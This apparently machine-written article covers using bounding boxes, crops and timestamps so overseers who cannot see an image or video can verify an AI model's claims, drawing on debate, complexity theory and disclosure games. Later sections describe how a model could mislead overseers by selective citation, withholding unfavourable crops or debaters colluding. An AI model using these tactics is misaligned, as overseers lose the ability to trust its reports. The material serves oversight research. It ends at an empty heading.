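# Bounding boxes, crops and timestamps as checkable evidence for overseers who cannot see the input

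## Checking claims about an image or recording one cannot inspect

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text, often with coordinates. Similar systems answer questions about video and sound. The overseer who judges whether the answers are right, whether a person or another model, often lacks access to the full input. One remedy is to require a pointer with every claim about what the system perceives. A pointer is any output that identifies a place or time in the input, such as a point, a box, a mask (an object's pixel-by-pixel outline), a timestamp or a time span. A tool or a person can then check the claim against that part of the input without going through the rest.

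### Who lacks the input

Sometimes the overseer is a model that cannot process images at all. In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had two vision-language models debate a question about an image before a text-only language model, which decided between their answers. They used a blind judge, meaning one that does not receive the image, to imitate an overseer with less expertise than the models it supervises. The judge read each debater's arguments and description of the image, and could not look anything up.

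Work on text offers a closer precedent for pointers. In some tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the judge could not see the source article but had a tool that checked whether a quoted passage appeared in it. In the paper's image task, the judge saw the image. Checking a quotation only requires comparing strings, which gives a yes or no answer, but checking a claim against part of an image requires perception, so whoever does it can be wrong.

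Blind and low-vision people who use image-describing apps face the same problem every day. Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, distinguish fabricated content (a family picture in an empty frame), misread content ("6mg" for "8mg") and omitted content (a warning label missing from the description of a medicine). To check a description, users compare several apps, rely on their other senses or ask a sighted person, all of which takes time. *Evaluating Visual Language Models on Visual Grounding for Visually Impaired People* (2026) argues that without a verifiable link to the image, these users must take the answer on faith. But *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) notes that the means of verification is often inaccessible to disabled users. For example, a blind user given a box drawn on a photograph still needs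 someone or something that can see to check what is inside it.

Other overseers can open any part of a recording and choose which claims to spot-check, but they don't have time to review all of it. According to *The utility of artificial intelligence in visualization of pediatric gastrointestinal mucosa*, a swallowed capsule camera takes 2 to 35 images per second for 8 to 10 hours, or more than 57,000 images even at the slowest rate. Police body cameras produce far more footage. According to the Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two*, Axon, the leading American supplier, holds more than 5,000 years of video, while supervisors who run random audits often review only a few videos a month. The University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* (2026) describes AI as a way to find problematic encounters in millions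 of hours of such footage.

Some reviewers cannot see the input for privacy reasons. Jacobs reports in *Meta's smart glasses raise privacy alarms as data labelers review intimate recordings* that contractors in Nairobi reviewed clips from Meta's glasses showing people using bathrooms and getting dressed. In its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), the European Data Protection Board lists medical facilities, schools and changing rooms among the places where recording may be inappropriate or illegal. The Board also holds that EU data protection law binds companies whose AI analyses the camera feed.

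Some companies now design their systems to restrict access to users' data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system in which nobody but the user, not even Apple's staff, can see the user's data, and none of it is kept after the response. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, reports that Google designed its glasses to redact bystanders' faces before its Gemini model processes an image, and that it keeps these images out of the user's Gemini history. Anyone who reviews that history later therefore has no image to check a bounding box against.

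A crop, the piece of image, video or audio that a tool cuts out at a pointer, exposes far less than an hour of footage, so pointers seem useful in such settings. But a rule as strict as Apple's denies staff even the crop. Either the protected system would have to run the check before the data are deleted, or the user would have to do it.

### From claim to check

For example, a vision-language model might process a video of a building site that the overseer cannot watch and output three claims: "the worker on the scaffold wears a harness", "nobody else is on the scaffold" and "the site looks orderly".

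The first step is to split the text into separate claims, because a pointer attached to a whole paragraph doesn't show which sentence it supports. For example, *VisExMEM* (2026), a method for scoring how well a text and an image match, prompts a model to split a statement into atomic claims and list the boxes a reader would need to verify each one. The model writes each box as four whole numbers between 0 and 1000, whatever the size of the image. For the harness claim, the output would be a time in the video and a box around the worker's torso.

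Next, a tool fetches the region. *EarthJev* (2026), a system for very large satellite and aerial images, maps the model's coordinates back onto the original image and crops a local view that includes some of the surroundings. The surroundings matter on the building site too, since a tight crop of straps and a chest does not show whether the worker is on a scaffold. For video, the lookup can be simpler. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (Sriram, Mokaria and Singh, 2026) describes a real system similar to the one in the example. It processes a shift's footage from body-worn and wall-mounted cameras and reports safety hazards, each with the number of one frame. A separate program converts that number to a file name and retrieves the timestamped picture.

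The tool has to be outside the model's control. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) explains why, using the example of inputs too large to show to a judge, such as a 10-gigapixel image of the sky. In the paper's proposal, two models argue before a human, and for large inputs they can reveal small regions. This works only if the models cannot fake the regions they reveal. The paper compares this to a coin toss, where arguing about heads or tails is pointless if nobody uncovers the coin. A model could forge crops it supplied itself, so it should supply only the coordinates and let the tool extract the pixels.

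Last, a checker compares the crop with the claim. The checker may be a detector (a program that finds objects of fixed types), a second model or a person, and need not be the overseer. A blind user, for instance, could leave the comparison to a sighted volunteer who sees only the crop. *EarthJev* trains its checker to tell good pointers from bad ones, using pointers derived from human annotations mixed with copies that have been shifted, rescaled or moved elsewhere.

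A checker also needs a way to withhold judgement. In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) trained a small model to score an answer together with the crops given as evidence for it, and the system abstains when the score falls below a threshold. The scoring model also receives the whole image. An overseer without access to the image could not run this check itself, but could delegate it to a trusted machine that has the file.

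### Five questions about a pointer

A pointer can pass one test and fail another, and a bare report that "the evidence checks out" hides which test somebody ran. Five questions need separate answers:

1. Does the pointer resolve to a real part of the input?
2. Does that part show what the model claims?
3. Does what it shows support the conclusion?
4. Did the model leave out anything relevant?
5. Did the model rely on that part when it answered?

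A few lines of code can check whether a pointer resolves. *SciEGQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about scientific documents, reports a "Valid Ratio", the share of pointers that name an existing page and a box whose corners are in the right order and within bounds. A timestamp of 14:05 in a twelve-minute video would fail an equivalent test. A box around the entire page is a degenerate pointer, one that passes an automatic check but tells the checker little. The test also depends on the form of the pointer. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) compares boxes with verbatim quotations. A retrieval program finds the block on the page that matches each quotation, so the model never has to produce coordinates.

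A crop may show exactly what the model says it shows without supporting the model's conclusion. A coiled rope in a crop, for instance, does not establish that the worker is secured against a fall. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines two relevant measures. Crops are relevant if a judge model finds that they support the answer given, and sufficient if a judge model that receives only the crops reaches the correct answer. Sufficiency is stricter, but computing it requires a reference answer, which an overseer in the field does not have. The overseer can still check whether a judge model given only the crops reaches the *same* answer as the original model.

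Omission is a fault of the whole report, so inspecting the cited region will not reveal it. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for judging answers to blind users, accordingly lists "evidence omission" (the answer leaves out something critical that is visible) separately from "unjustified inference" (the answer goes beyond the visible evidence and states the result as fact). Selective citation occurs when a model points to genuine regions but leaves out others that would change the conclusion.

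A pointer is faithful if the model's answer depended on the evidence it points to. Liu and colleagues ask for causal consistency, meaning that the cited regions must contribute causally to the answer and not merely accompany it. Looking at a crop cannot show this, because reliance is a fact about the model, not the scene. Checking it takes an experiment on the model, such as swapping the crop for another and seeing whether the answer changes.

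On the building site, the harness claim gives little trouble until the last of these. The tool can cut out the torso and a checker can look for straps. The model, however, may have written "harness" because workers on scaffolds usually wear one, and drawn the box afterwards. An overseer who cares only about this worker can ignore that, since the straps are in the picture either way. An overseer who means to trust the next hundred answers unchecked cannot. (One crop also covers one moment. If the claim is about the whole shift, the minutes that the model did not cite matter as well.)

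The claim "Nobody else is on the scaffold" is hard to check because the model may have left someone out. A box around the one visible worker proves that a worker is there, but not that the far end of the planks is empty. A box around the whole scaffold gives the checker a region to inspect, but they must then search all of it in every frame, which is the work a pointer should save. *PointRL* (2026), a method for training models to point, treats number and uniqueness as separate constraints because testing whether a point falls inside the right region cannot settle them. Existing report formats have the same difficulty. *VisExMEM* permits an empty list of boxes when no meaningful localised evidence exists. The system of Sriram and colleagues gives a frame number for every hazard, but its "no hazards" field holds only true or false.

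The claim "the site looks orderly" is hard to check because accurate evidence may not be enough to support it. The model can point to a neat stack of planks, and the crop will confirm that the stack is there. But without a stated standard for "orderly", two careful checkers may disagree about whether such stacks are enough. The model can also select the stack and leave out the rubble behind it.

### Measuring overlap

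Researchers who know where the right region is can score a pointer by its overlap with that region. Write P for the pointer's region and G for the true region, the "ground truth" that an annotator has drawn. The two common scores are

IoU = area of (P ∩ G) / area of (P ∪ G)

IoGT = area of (P ∩ G) / area of G

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area shared by two regions by the total area they cover, so the score falls if a box is too large or misses part of the target. Intersection over ground truth (IoGT) is the fraction of the true region that the box covers, regardless of the box's size. Both also work for time spans, measured in seconds instead of pixels.

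Suppose the harness fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels in a frame of 1920 by 1080.

| Pointer | Area of pointer | Overlap with harness | IoU | IoGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box over the left half of the harness | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Box of 200 by 200 that contains the harness | 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Box around the whole frame | 2,073,600 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 |

The half-harness box scores higher than the roomy box on IoU, although a checker would prefer the roomy box. Rodriguez and Rohrbach use IoGT because a crop need not fit the object tightly, but it must contain enough of it to answer the question. When there are several true regions, they take the crop that covers each one best, average the scores, and count the evidence as well located if the average is at least 0.75. The roomy box passes this test and the half-harness box fails. The whole frame also passes,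 so IoGT needs a separate limit on size if degenerate pointers are a concern.

The overseer of the building site cannot calculate either score, because they have no annotated harness to compare with. The scores are used beforehand to grade models and checkers on labelled material.

### Soundness, completeness and exhaustiveness

Two further terms, soundness and completeness, come from proof theory and describe the checking procedure rather than a single pointer. A procedure is sound if it rarely accepts false claims, and complete if an honest system can get its true claims accepted. Neither measure means much without the other, because a checker can be perfectly sound by rejecting every claim or perfectly complete by accepting every claim.

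Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) apply the terms to images in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. Their classifier, Arthur, sees only the parts of an image that another program selects. One selector, Merlin, picks parts that should lead Arthur to the correct class, and another, Morgana, picks parts that should mislead it. Arthur is not told which of them made the selection and may answer "Don't know!". Completeness is the probability that Arthur classifies correctly on Merlin's parts. Soundness is the probability that Arthur either classifies correctly or answers "Don't know!" on Morgana's parts. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies both measures to selections of higher-level concepts instead of pixels.

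A report is exhaustive if it leaves nothing out, which is what "complete" means in everyday speech. Exhaustiveness is independent of the other two properties. Suppose the building-site model reports only that the worker wears a harness, the tool fetches the crop, and the checker rightly accepts the claim. The procedure has worked correctly, but the report is not exhaustive if there is an uncovered shaft at the foot of the scaffold.

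## Theory: what a pointer can prove about presence, absence and number

A single crop settled the harness claim on the building site, but checking "nobody else is on the scaffold" required searching the whole scaffold. Better models and tighter boxes do not remove this difference, because it comes from the logic of the two claims.

In computer science, a witness is a piece of evidence that makes a claim easy to verify. If an image is divided into a grid of tiles, a single tile that shows a person is a witness for "there is a person". The only witness for "there is no person" is the whole grid, because a checker who has inspected every tile but one and found no person still can't rule out a person in the last tile.

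### Witnesses and complexity classes

Irving and colleagues relate this asymmetry to complexity theory, which sorts yes-or-no questions by the resources needed to answer them. In their analogy, an algorithm H replaces the human judge and must run in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. The class of questions the judge can settle grows with the number of statements it hears before deciding. In the formulas, ∃ means "there exists" and ∀ means "for every".

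| What the judge hears | Formula | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | H(q) | P |
| One statement x | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A statement x and an opponent's reply y | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| n alternating statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, …) | ΣₙP |
| A number of statements that grows polynomially with the question | the same, with more terms | PSPACE |

NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a witness that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, however hard the witness is to find. For example, filling in a large sudoku grid can take very long, but checking a filled grid does not. "Is there a person in this image?" has the same form, with the pointer as the witness. Membership in NP does not guarantee a witness for a "no", and there is no obvious short proof that an unsolvable sudoku has no solution.

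At the next level up, Σ₂P, the answer is "yes" if somebody can make a statement x that no reply y defeats. "Exactly three people are on the scaffold" fits this form if x consists of three pointers and y is the opponent's attempt to point to a fourth person. "Nobody is on the scaffold" also fits, with the bare claim as x and a pointer to somebody as y.

Irving and colleagues stress that these are analogies. A computer with access to the file can scan a few hundred tiles in moments, so checking that something is absent from an image is not computationally hard. But an overseer cannot inspect the input this way, so the table is still a guide to which claims one party can prove alone and which need a second party to challenge them.

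### What pointers establish for each type of claim

**Presence.** A checker needs only one pointer and one look to assess a claim such as "There is a worker on the scaffold". The checker can still misread the crop, and some things that are present do not occupy a compact region. For *PadChest-GR* (2024), a dataset of chest X-rays, radiologists drew boxes around positive findings where they could localise them. They were instructed not to draw a box for a diffuse finding that would fill more than half of the image.

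**Attribute.** One crop can also be enough to check "the worker's helmet is red", if it shows enough to identify the worker. The same is true of the negative claim "this worker has no helmet on", because a worn helmet could only be on the head, and one crop can cover the head. What the crop must show depends on what the model denies. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, separate denials of an object's existence from denials of an attribute, an event or a relation. Evidence about whether an object is present bears directly only on denials of existence, so finding a bowl does not settle whether a fruit is in it.

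Short witnesses for missing parts also need a checker that reports what is in the crop, not what is usually there. *MissingBench-Verified* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten vision-language models on familiar objects with an expected part removed. The models repeatedly reported the part as present, sometimes even when an external tool had found evidence that it was missing. The test set is small and is presented as a diagnostic, not as an estimate of how common the error is.

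Three pointers prove a claim of **"at least three"** people if each shows a different person. In a still image, boxes that are well apart usually do, although a pole in front of one worker can produce two boxes that each look like a person. Video is harder because crops from three moments may show the same worker three times. The model should then take all three crops from one frame, or the checker must be able to tell the workers apart. Pointers to three people, however many there are, cannot show whether there is a fourth.

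The claim that an image shows "exactly three" people combines "at least three" with "there is no fourth". Pointers prove the first part, but the second is a claim about absence in the rest of the image. Either part can be false, so an objector can refute the count by pointing to a fourth person or by showing that two of the pointers mark the same person. "At most three" is only the absence claim, so the model's own pointers do nothing to prove it.

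Proving that "the man in the blue vest is the only person on the scaffold" takes one pointer to the man and a search of the rest of the scaffold. Superlatives also require a search. In Irving and colleagues' example of choosing the best holiday destination, a judge who can compare any two places needs only the proposal and an opponent's better alternative, if there is one. Likewise, a checker can reject "the tallest crane on the site" after seeing one taller crane, but accepting the claim means trusting that nobody could find a taller one.

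Proving that an object is absent usually requires searching the whole area, but sometimes something visible rules the object out. Irving and colleagues note of their experiment with handwritten digits that a debater could have proved "not an 8" by revealing black where an 8 would be white, had the rules not restricted the debaters to nonzero pixels. Similarly, a crop can prove that no lorry is in a loading bay if it shows the bay's whole floor empty, but no such crop can prove that no lorry is on the site.

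### Checking an absence by sampling

A checker who cannot search everything can search a random part. Suppose an image has 400 tiles, one of them holds a person, and the model claims that nobody is there. If the checker inspects m different tiles at random, the chance of finding the person is

m / 400

Suppose a model falsely claims that an object is absent from an image, and the object lies in one of the image's 400 tiles. A checker who inspects 40 tiles has a 10% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the checker must inspect 380 tiles, which is almost as much work as inspecting them all. The checker must also draw the tiles at random after the model has made its claim, because a model that chose the tiles or knew them in advance could make the claim only when those tiles were empty.

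Sampling works much better against large errors. If 20 of the 400 tiles hold people, 40 random tiles catch at least one person about 88% of the time, and 55 tiles are enough for 95%. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes interactive proofs of proximity, in which a verifier reads only a small part of the input, with help from a prover that has all of it. To be sound, the verifier only has to reject inputs that are "far" from valid, measured for example by the fraction of positions that differ. This is because a verifier that cannot read everything gains assurance only that the statement is close to a correct one, as *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms* (2020) explains. An image with one hidden person differs from an empty image in one tile, the smallest difference that can make an absence claim false.

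A cleverer search order does not help in the worst case. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) study claims that a debater breaks into sub-claims, and measure how easily a decisive error can go unnoticed among them. Their measure, fractional block sensitivity, equals n for a claim that holds only if all n sub-claims hold. "Nobody is in the image" is such a claim, with one sub-claim per tile. For a single layer of sub-claims like this, their theorem implies that for any checker with m looks, there is a false case whose probability of being accepted is at most m/n below that of the true case. With 40 looks at 400 tiles, the gap is at most 10 percentage points, the same as for random sampling. The theorem also covers checkers that choose each look based on earlier ones and question the model as they go.

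Real images are easier to check than the worst case, because a checker who knows that people stand on planks can skip the tiles that show only sky. The same arithmetic still applies to the remaining tiles.

Claims that can tolerate some errors need far fewer checks. Li and colleagues give the example of a majority vote in which a debater marks two-thirds of the items as supporting a claim. If the majority actually goes the other way, at least a sixth of all items must be falsely marked, so one random check among the marked items finds a false one with a probability of at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. Eleven such checks would catch a false claim that "most of this satellite image is forest" about 96% of the time, whether the image has 400 tiles or 400,000. In their protocol, an opponent may also object that a claim is too sensitive to single errors, and the debater who made it then loses. If the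 limit on sensitivity is strict, a model could not defend "nobody is in the image" tile by tile even when it was true.

These figures assume a checker that never errs. If the checker wrongly reports a person in 1% of empty tiles, a full search of 400 tiles will produce about four false alarms, and somebody has to resolve them before a true claim of absence can pass.

### What an opponent changes

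Suppose a second model has seen the whole image and is rewarded for exposing the first model's errors. If the first model falsely claims that nobody is in the image, the second can name the tile that shows a person, and the checker can refute the claim by looking at one tile instead of 380. This works because the second model only has to show that a person is present, which one tile is enough to prove.

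If the claim is true, the opponent has nothing to show, and the checker accepts the claim because no valid objection arrived. How strongly this silence supports the claim depends on the opponent. Suppose one in five claims of "nobody there" is false. If the opponent would expose 90% of the false ones, its silence lowers the chance of error from 20% to about 2.4%. An opponent that has inspected only 40 of the 400 tiles would expose 10% of them, and its silence lowers the chance only to about 18%. The limit that Li and colleagues prove counts the opponent's looks together with the judge's. It therefore applies to an opponent that must search for the flaw, but does not rule out refutation in a few looks by one that already knows where the flaw is.

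Opponents can also settle disputed counts. Irving and colleagues describe a method for counting prime numbers that also works for images. Suppose a model claims that a crowd photograph of 1,024 tiles shows 3,127 people, and the opponent disagrees. The model must divide the total between the two halves of the image. If the total is wrong and the two numbers add up to it, at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count. The model then divides the count for that half, and the process repeats until a single tile is left after ten halvings. The checker only has to confirm that each pair of numbers adds up and count the people in the last tile.

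The method needs a rule for people who straddle a border, such as assigning each person to the tile that contains their head. An honest model must also get the count in each tile right, not just the total. A model that estimates crowds well overall but miscounts individual tiles will lose to an opponent that steers the dispute to one of those errors, so the procedure is sound but not complete.

The model could also write out everything at once. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses an exchange in which one debater records every step of a computation and the other names a single faulty step. For a computation of s elementary steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits: the location of the alleged fault, the recorded result of that step and its two inputs. In the crowd example, the model would list 1,024 tile counts and the 1,023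 sums that combine them, and the checker would inspect one sum or one tile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that an input of a million bits would take around 20 queries. They also prove that any question whose answer depends on all n bits of the input takes at least about log₂ n queries, so the judge cannot do much better.

Counts suit this treatment because the parts add up to the whole by a rule everyone accepts. Other questions can take much longer to settle. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) shows that in the worst case a debate needs as many rounds as there are relevant features. A dishonest debater can then stall until the judge loses patience and relies on a first impression.

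All these savings depend on an opponent who is able and willing to object. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and leave open whether the savings remain without it. Irving and colleagues require debaters of roughly equal strength, and propose using two copies of one model. But if both copies overlook the same person in an image, neither will object. The errors that Guo and colleagues found recurred across ten models, so even an opponent from another developer may make the same mistake.

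An opponent's willingness to challenge false claims depends on training. Irving and colleagues make the game zero-sum because debaters who shared a reward for seeming honest could collude on consistent lies. They also describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to expose lies through lack of practice, and then one starts lying again and wins. An opponent that had forgotten how to expose lies would leave both true and false claims unchallenged. Even a capable and willing opponent may have no false statement to attack if a model misleads by omission.

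### When missing evidence licenses a negative answer

Without an opponent, a checker needs some other reason to treat "I found none" as "there is none". The simplest is a complete list. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a text-based household simulation, where a simulated user tells it where objects are and is sometimes wrong. The agent may conclude that an object is not in a place only if it has inspected the place, received a full list of the contents and found the object missing from the list. Until then, it treats the user's claim as unknown, not false. In one run, the user says that a saltshaker is in a cabinet. The agent finds the cabinet closed, so the claim remains unknown. It then opens the cabinet and reads that it holds a glass bottle and a plate. It rejects the claim about this cabinet and draws no conclusion about any other.

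When its inspections were complete, the agent judged all 972 test claims correctly. Cheng and colleagues point out that this follows from the set-up, since the simulation guarantees that its lists are complete. A photograph of an open cabinet isn't guaranteed to show everything inside, because the saltshaker may be behind the plate.

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a "certified negative". The evidence must cover its own scope completely, and that scope must contain the scope of the question. The paper's example asks whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. An official index of all the conference's papers justifies a "no" if the phrase does not appear. The top 20 search results do not, because they may be incomplete, and a complete index of the main track does not, because it covers only part of the conference.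 This holds even if all three sources show the same titles. On the building site, a full search of the scaffold in the frame at 14:05 certifies that nobody else was there at 14:05, but the claim about the shift remains unknown.

Min and colleagues tested whether language models apply this distinction, using 2,500 pairs of text questions. The two versions in each pair had the same question and the same facts, none of which supported a "yes", and differed only in the coverage of the evidence. The study measured over-closure, the share of cases with insufficient coverage in which the model answered "no", and under-closure, the share of cases with sufficient coverage in which it answered "unknown".

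| Model | Over-closure, plain prompt | Under-closure, plain prompt | Over-closure, with the rule and step-by-step reasoning | Under-closure, with the rule and step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2% | 21.6% | 27.9% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 24.8% | 4.9% |

The models did worst when only the type of source implied that the evidence was partial, correctly answering "unknown" in at most 28% of those cases across the main prompts. These models are small, and larger ones may do better, but the error matters for pointers because crops rarely come with a description of what they leave out. An overseer who relies on a language model to check claims of absence should therefore state separately which area and period the search covered, and compare that with the claim.

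CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a text matches an image, tends to respond to the objects a text mentions and ignore the "no" in front of them. Pokhrel and colleagues report that on one set of four-option questions, it chose correctly 69.1% of the time when the right description was affirmative but only 6.8% when it was purely negative, below the 25% expected from guessing. They get better results by measuring how strongly the image suggests the denied object and reversing the score. But their method ranks competing descriptions, and they do not offer it as a way to verify absence.

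*PROVE* (Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and scores absence itself. Its system divides an image into 196 patches and estimates the evidence for and against each one belonging to the object in the query. Each patch starts with no evidence either way. Training teaches the system to leave every patch near that state when the object is absent, and to build up evidence in at least some patches when it is present. The absence score is the negative of the total evidence in the strongest patch, so it is high only if no patch has much evidence. Averaging over several of the strongest patches works about equally well, and Nautiyal and colleagues conclude that absence shows up as a lack of evidence across the whole image. The system therefore has no particular region to point to as evidence that an object is absent.

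Given one query for an absent object and one for a present object, the score ranks them correctly 85% of the time for people and 81% for other objects. At the chosen threshold, the system rejects about two-thirds of queries for absent objects, but also 7% of queries for people who are present and 13% of queries for other objects that are present. If half of all queries named something present, about one in ten "absent" verdicts would be wrong for people, and about one in six for other objects. The system also shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels before scoring it, so a distant worker on a large site could disappear.

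## Theory: true citations that mislead by what they leave out

A crop can prove that something is present, yet the conclusion drawn from it may be false. Suppose the building site has an open shaft in one floor, and the model reports that a barrier fences it off. It points to a stretch of red-and-white barrier with the edge of the opening behind it. The tool cuts out the right pixels, the barrier is there, and a careful checker accepts the claim. But this is selective citation, because the model cited only the fenced side. A crop twice as wide would show that the barrier stops halfway round the shaft.

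Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LookWise*, give a real example of a crop that misled a model. They showed a vision-language model a street photograph and asked what is prohibited when driving there. It correctly answered "speeding" from the whole photograph. When they added an enlarged crop of the signs "20 ZONE" and "SLOW DOWN!", it answered "slow down", which is what the signs tell drivers to do. Nobody picked the crop to deceive the model, and Shen and colleagues use the example to criticise methods that crop every image automatically. The model also still had the whole photograph, whereas a blind judge would have had only the crop.

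### Withholding without forging

Economists study selective evidence with disclosure games, in which a sender can withhold evidence from a receiver but cannot forge it. A model whose crops come from a trusted tool is in the sender's position. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) gives the example of new hedge funds, which trade privately before they admit outside investors. A fund's manager cannot invent returns, but can start the published record just after a period of poor returns, because investors do not know when trading began.

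In the simplest disclosure game, the informed party gains nothing by withholding evidence. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) traces this result, known as unravelling, to Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). Suppose a scaffold is equally likely to be good, fair or poor, worth 2, 1 or 0 points respectively. The model knows which it is and can either prove it with a crop or cite nothing. The overseer rates the scaffold at its expected value, and the model's reward rises with the rating.

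1. If the model never cited anything, the overseer would rate every scaffold at the average, 1. A model that has seen a good scaffold does better by showing it, for a rating of 2.
2. Silence then means that the scaffold is fair or poor, so it earns only 0.5. A model that has seen a fair scaffold now does better by showing it, for a rating of 1.
3. Silence then means that the scaffold is poor, and it earns 0. The model gains nothing by withholding.

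This reasoning holds only if the overseer knows that the model has something to show. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect their firms' future earnings. Dye's answer, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that managers sometimes have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have no information.

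Suppose the camera has a clear view of the scaffold 80% of the time, and the overseer cannot tell when. If the model cites nothing, either it had no view, in which case the scaffold is worth 1 on average, or it saw a poor scaffold and withheld the crop. The expected value is

(0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ⅓ × 0) / (0.2 + 0.8 × ⅓) ≈ 0.43

A model that withholds evidence of a poor scaffold therefore gets 0.43 instead of 0. If it had a clear view only half the time, silence would get it 0.75. An honest model that really had no view also gets 0.43, even though its scaffold is worth 1 on average. Smith shows that full disclosure cannot be an equilibrium in a three-type game like this if there is any chance that the sender is uninformed, and an overseer who cannot see the input can rarely rule that out.

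The same problem arises when the overseer knows that the model has evidence but not how much. In Shin (2003), as Jiang summarises it, the sender holds favourable and unfavourable signals and may disclose any subset of them. Three crops of fastened harnesses could come from a site with three workers or from one with ten. Jiang points out that in the hedge-fund case no disclosed record is long enough to remove the suspicion, because the full record may always be longer. An overseer of video has less of this problem if the tool reports the length of the file, although the length does not show how many workers were in view.

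Deducting points for each crop, for example to protect privacy, also encourages silence. Suppose the deduction is 0.6 points per crop, and the overseer knows that the model saw the scaffold. The model will still show a good scaffold, because it scores 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 for showing it and only 0.5 for staying silent. But it would score only 0.4 for showing a fair scaffold, so the model cites neither fair nor poor scaffolds.

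Withholding can also succeed because the overseer can only accept or reject. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, analyse messages that must contain the truth but not the whole truth. Suppose overseers approve any scaffold with an expected value of at least 1.5. The model shows them a crop that rules out a poor scaffold but is consistent with either a good or a fair one. The expected value is then 1.5, so they approve, although they would reject a scaffold they knew was only fair. A model with a good scaffold has no reason to send a clearer crop, because approval is already the best result it can get.

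Shishkin and colleagues describe a similar case where quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the buyer requires an average of 0.75. A seller who groups everything above 0.5 together makes the sale half the time, twice as often as under full disclosure. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium of these games, and the best one for the receiver. To reach it, the overseer has to assume the worst case consistent with each vague crop.

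### When the overseer chooses what to check

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) lets the listener choose what to verify. A speaker knows two facts and wants the listener to accept a request, whether or not the facts justify it. The listener can check only one of the facts. Under the paper's random-check rule, the speaker first makes a statement about each fact. The listener then tosses a coin to decide which fact to check, and accepts the request if the statement about that fact is true.

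Suppose the overseer can look at only one crop, and a building site is acceptable only if the harness is fastened and the shaft is covered. The table gives the probability of a wrong decision for three kinds of site.

| Rule | Both in order | Only the harness in order | Only the shaft in order | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses the crop | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The overseer always checks the harness | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
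| The overseer rejects every site | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The overseer checks one at random | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can bring the sum below 1. Suppose the model reports that the harness and the shaft are both in order. Rejecting the report is an error if the report is true. If the overseer checks only the harness, a site where only the harness is in order can pass with the same report, and the same problem arises with the shaft. Choosing among these options at random spreads the error across the three kinds of site without reducing the total.

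The random check therefore doesn't lower the total here compared with always checking the harness, but it gives every defect some chance of being caught. In other cases it also lowers the total. Suppose there are three items, each equally likely to be in order or not, and a site is acceptable if at least two are in order. The model names two items that it says are in order, and the overseer checks one of them at random. This rule errs in 3/16 of cases, whereas the best rule without randomness errs in 1/4.

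Letting the speaker choose the evidence is sometimes better than a random check. In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, two facts are each scored from 0 to 1, all combinations are equally likely, and the request is justified if the scores add up to at least 1. The best rule is to accept if the speaker can show one score of at least ⅔. This rule is wrong one time in six, compared with one time in four for the random check. An overseer may therefore let a model pick its best crop if the standard for accepting it is high enough.

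With two facts, the best rule errs at most a third of the time. If a share δ of requests is justified, rejecting everything errs with probability δ, and the random check errs with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. At least one of these is always ⅓ or less. But the theory assumes that the listener knows which facts matter. An overseer who doesn't know that the site has a shaft cannot include it among the facts to check.

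An overseer could also decide in advance which evidence is good enough. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas, 2020) shows that finding the best such rule is hard in general. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a rule that comes within any factor smaller than 2 of the best one's success. Always accepting or always rejecting, whichever is right more often, achieves a factor of 2. The problem becomes easy if every acceptable case has one piece of evidence that is at least as hard for unacceptable cases to imitate as any of its other evidence. A photograph of the whole rim of the shaft might be such evidence.

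### How selectors and checkers settle on uninformative evidence

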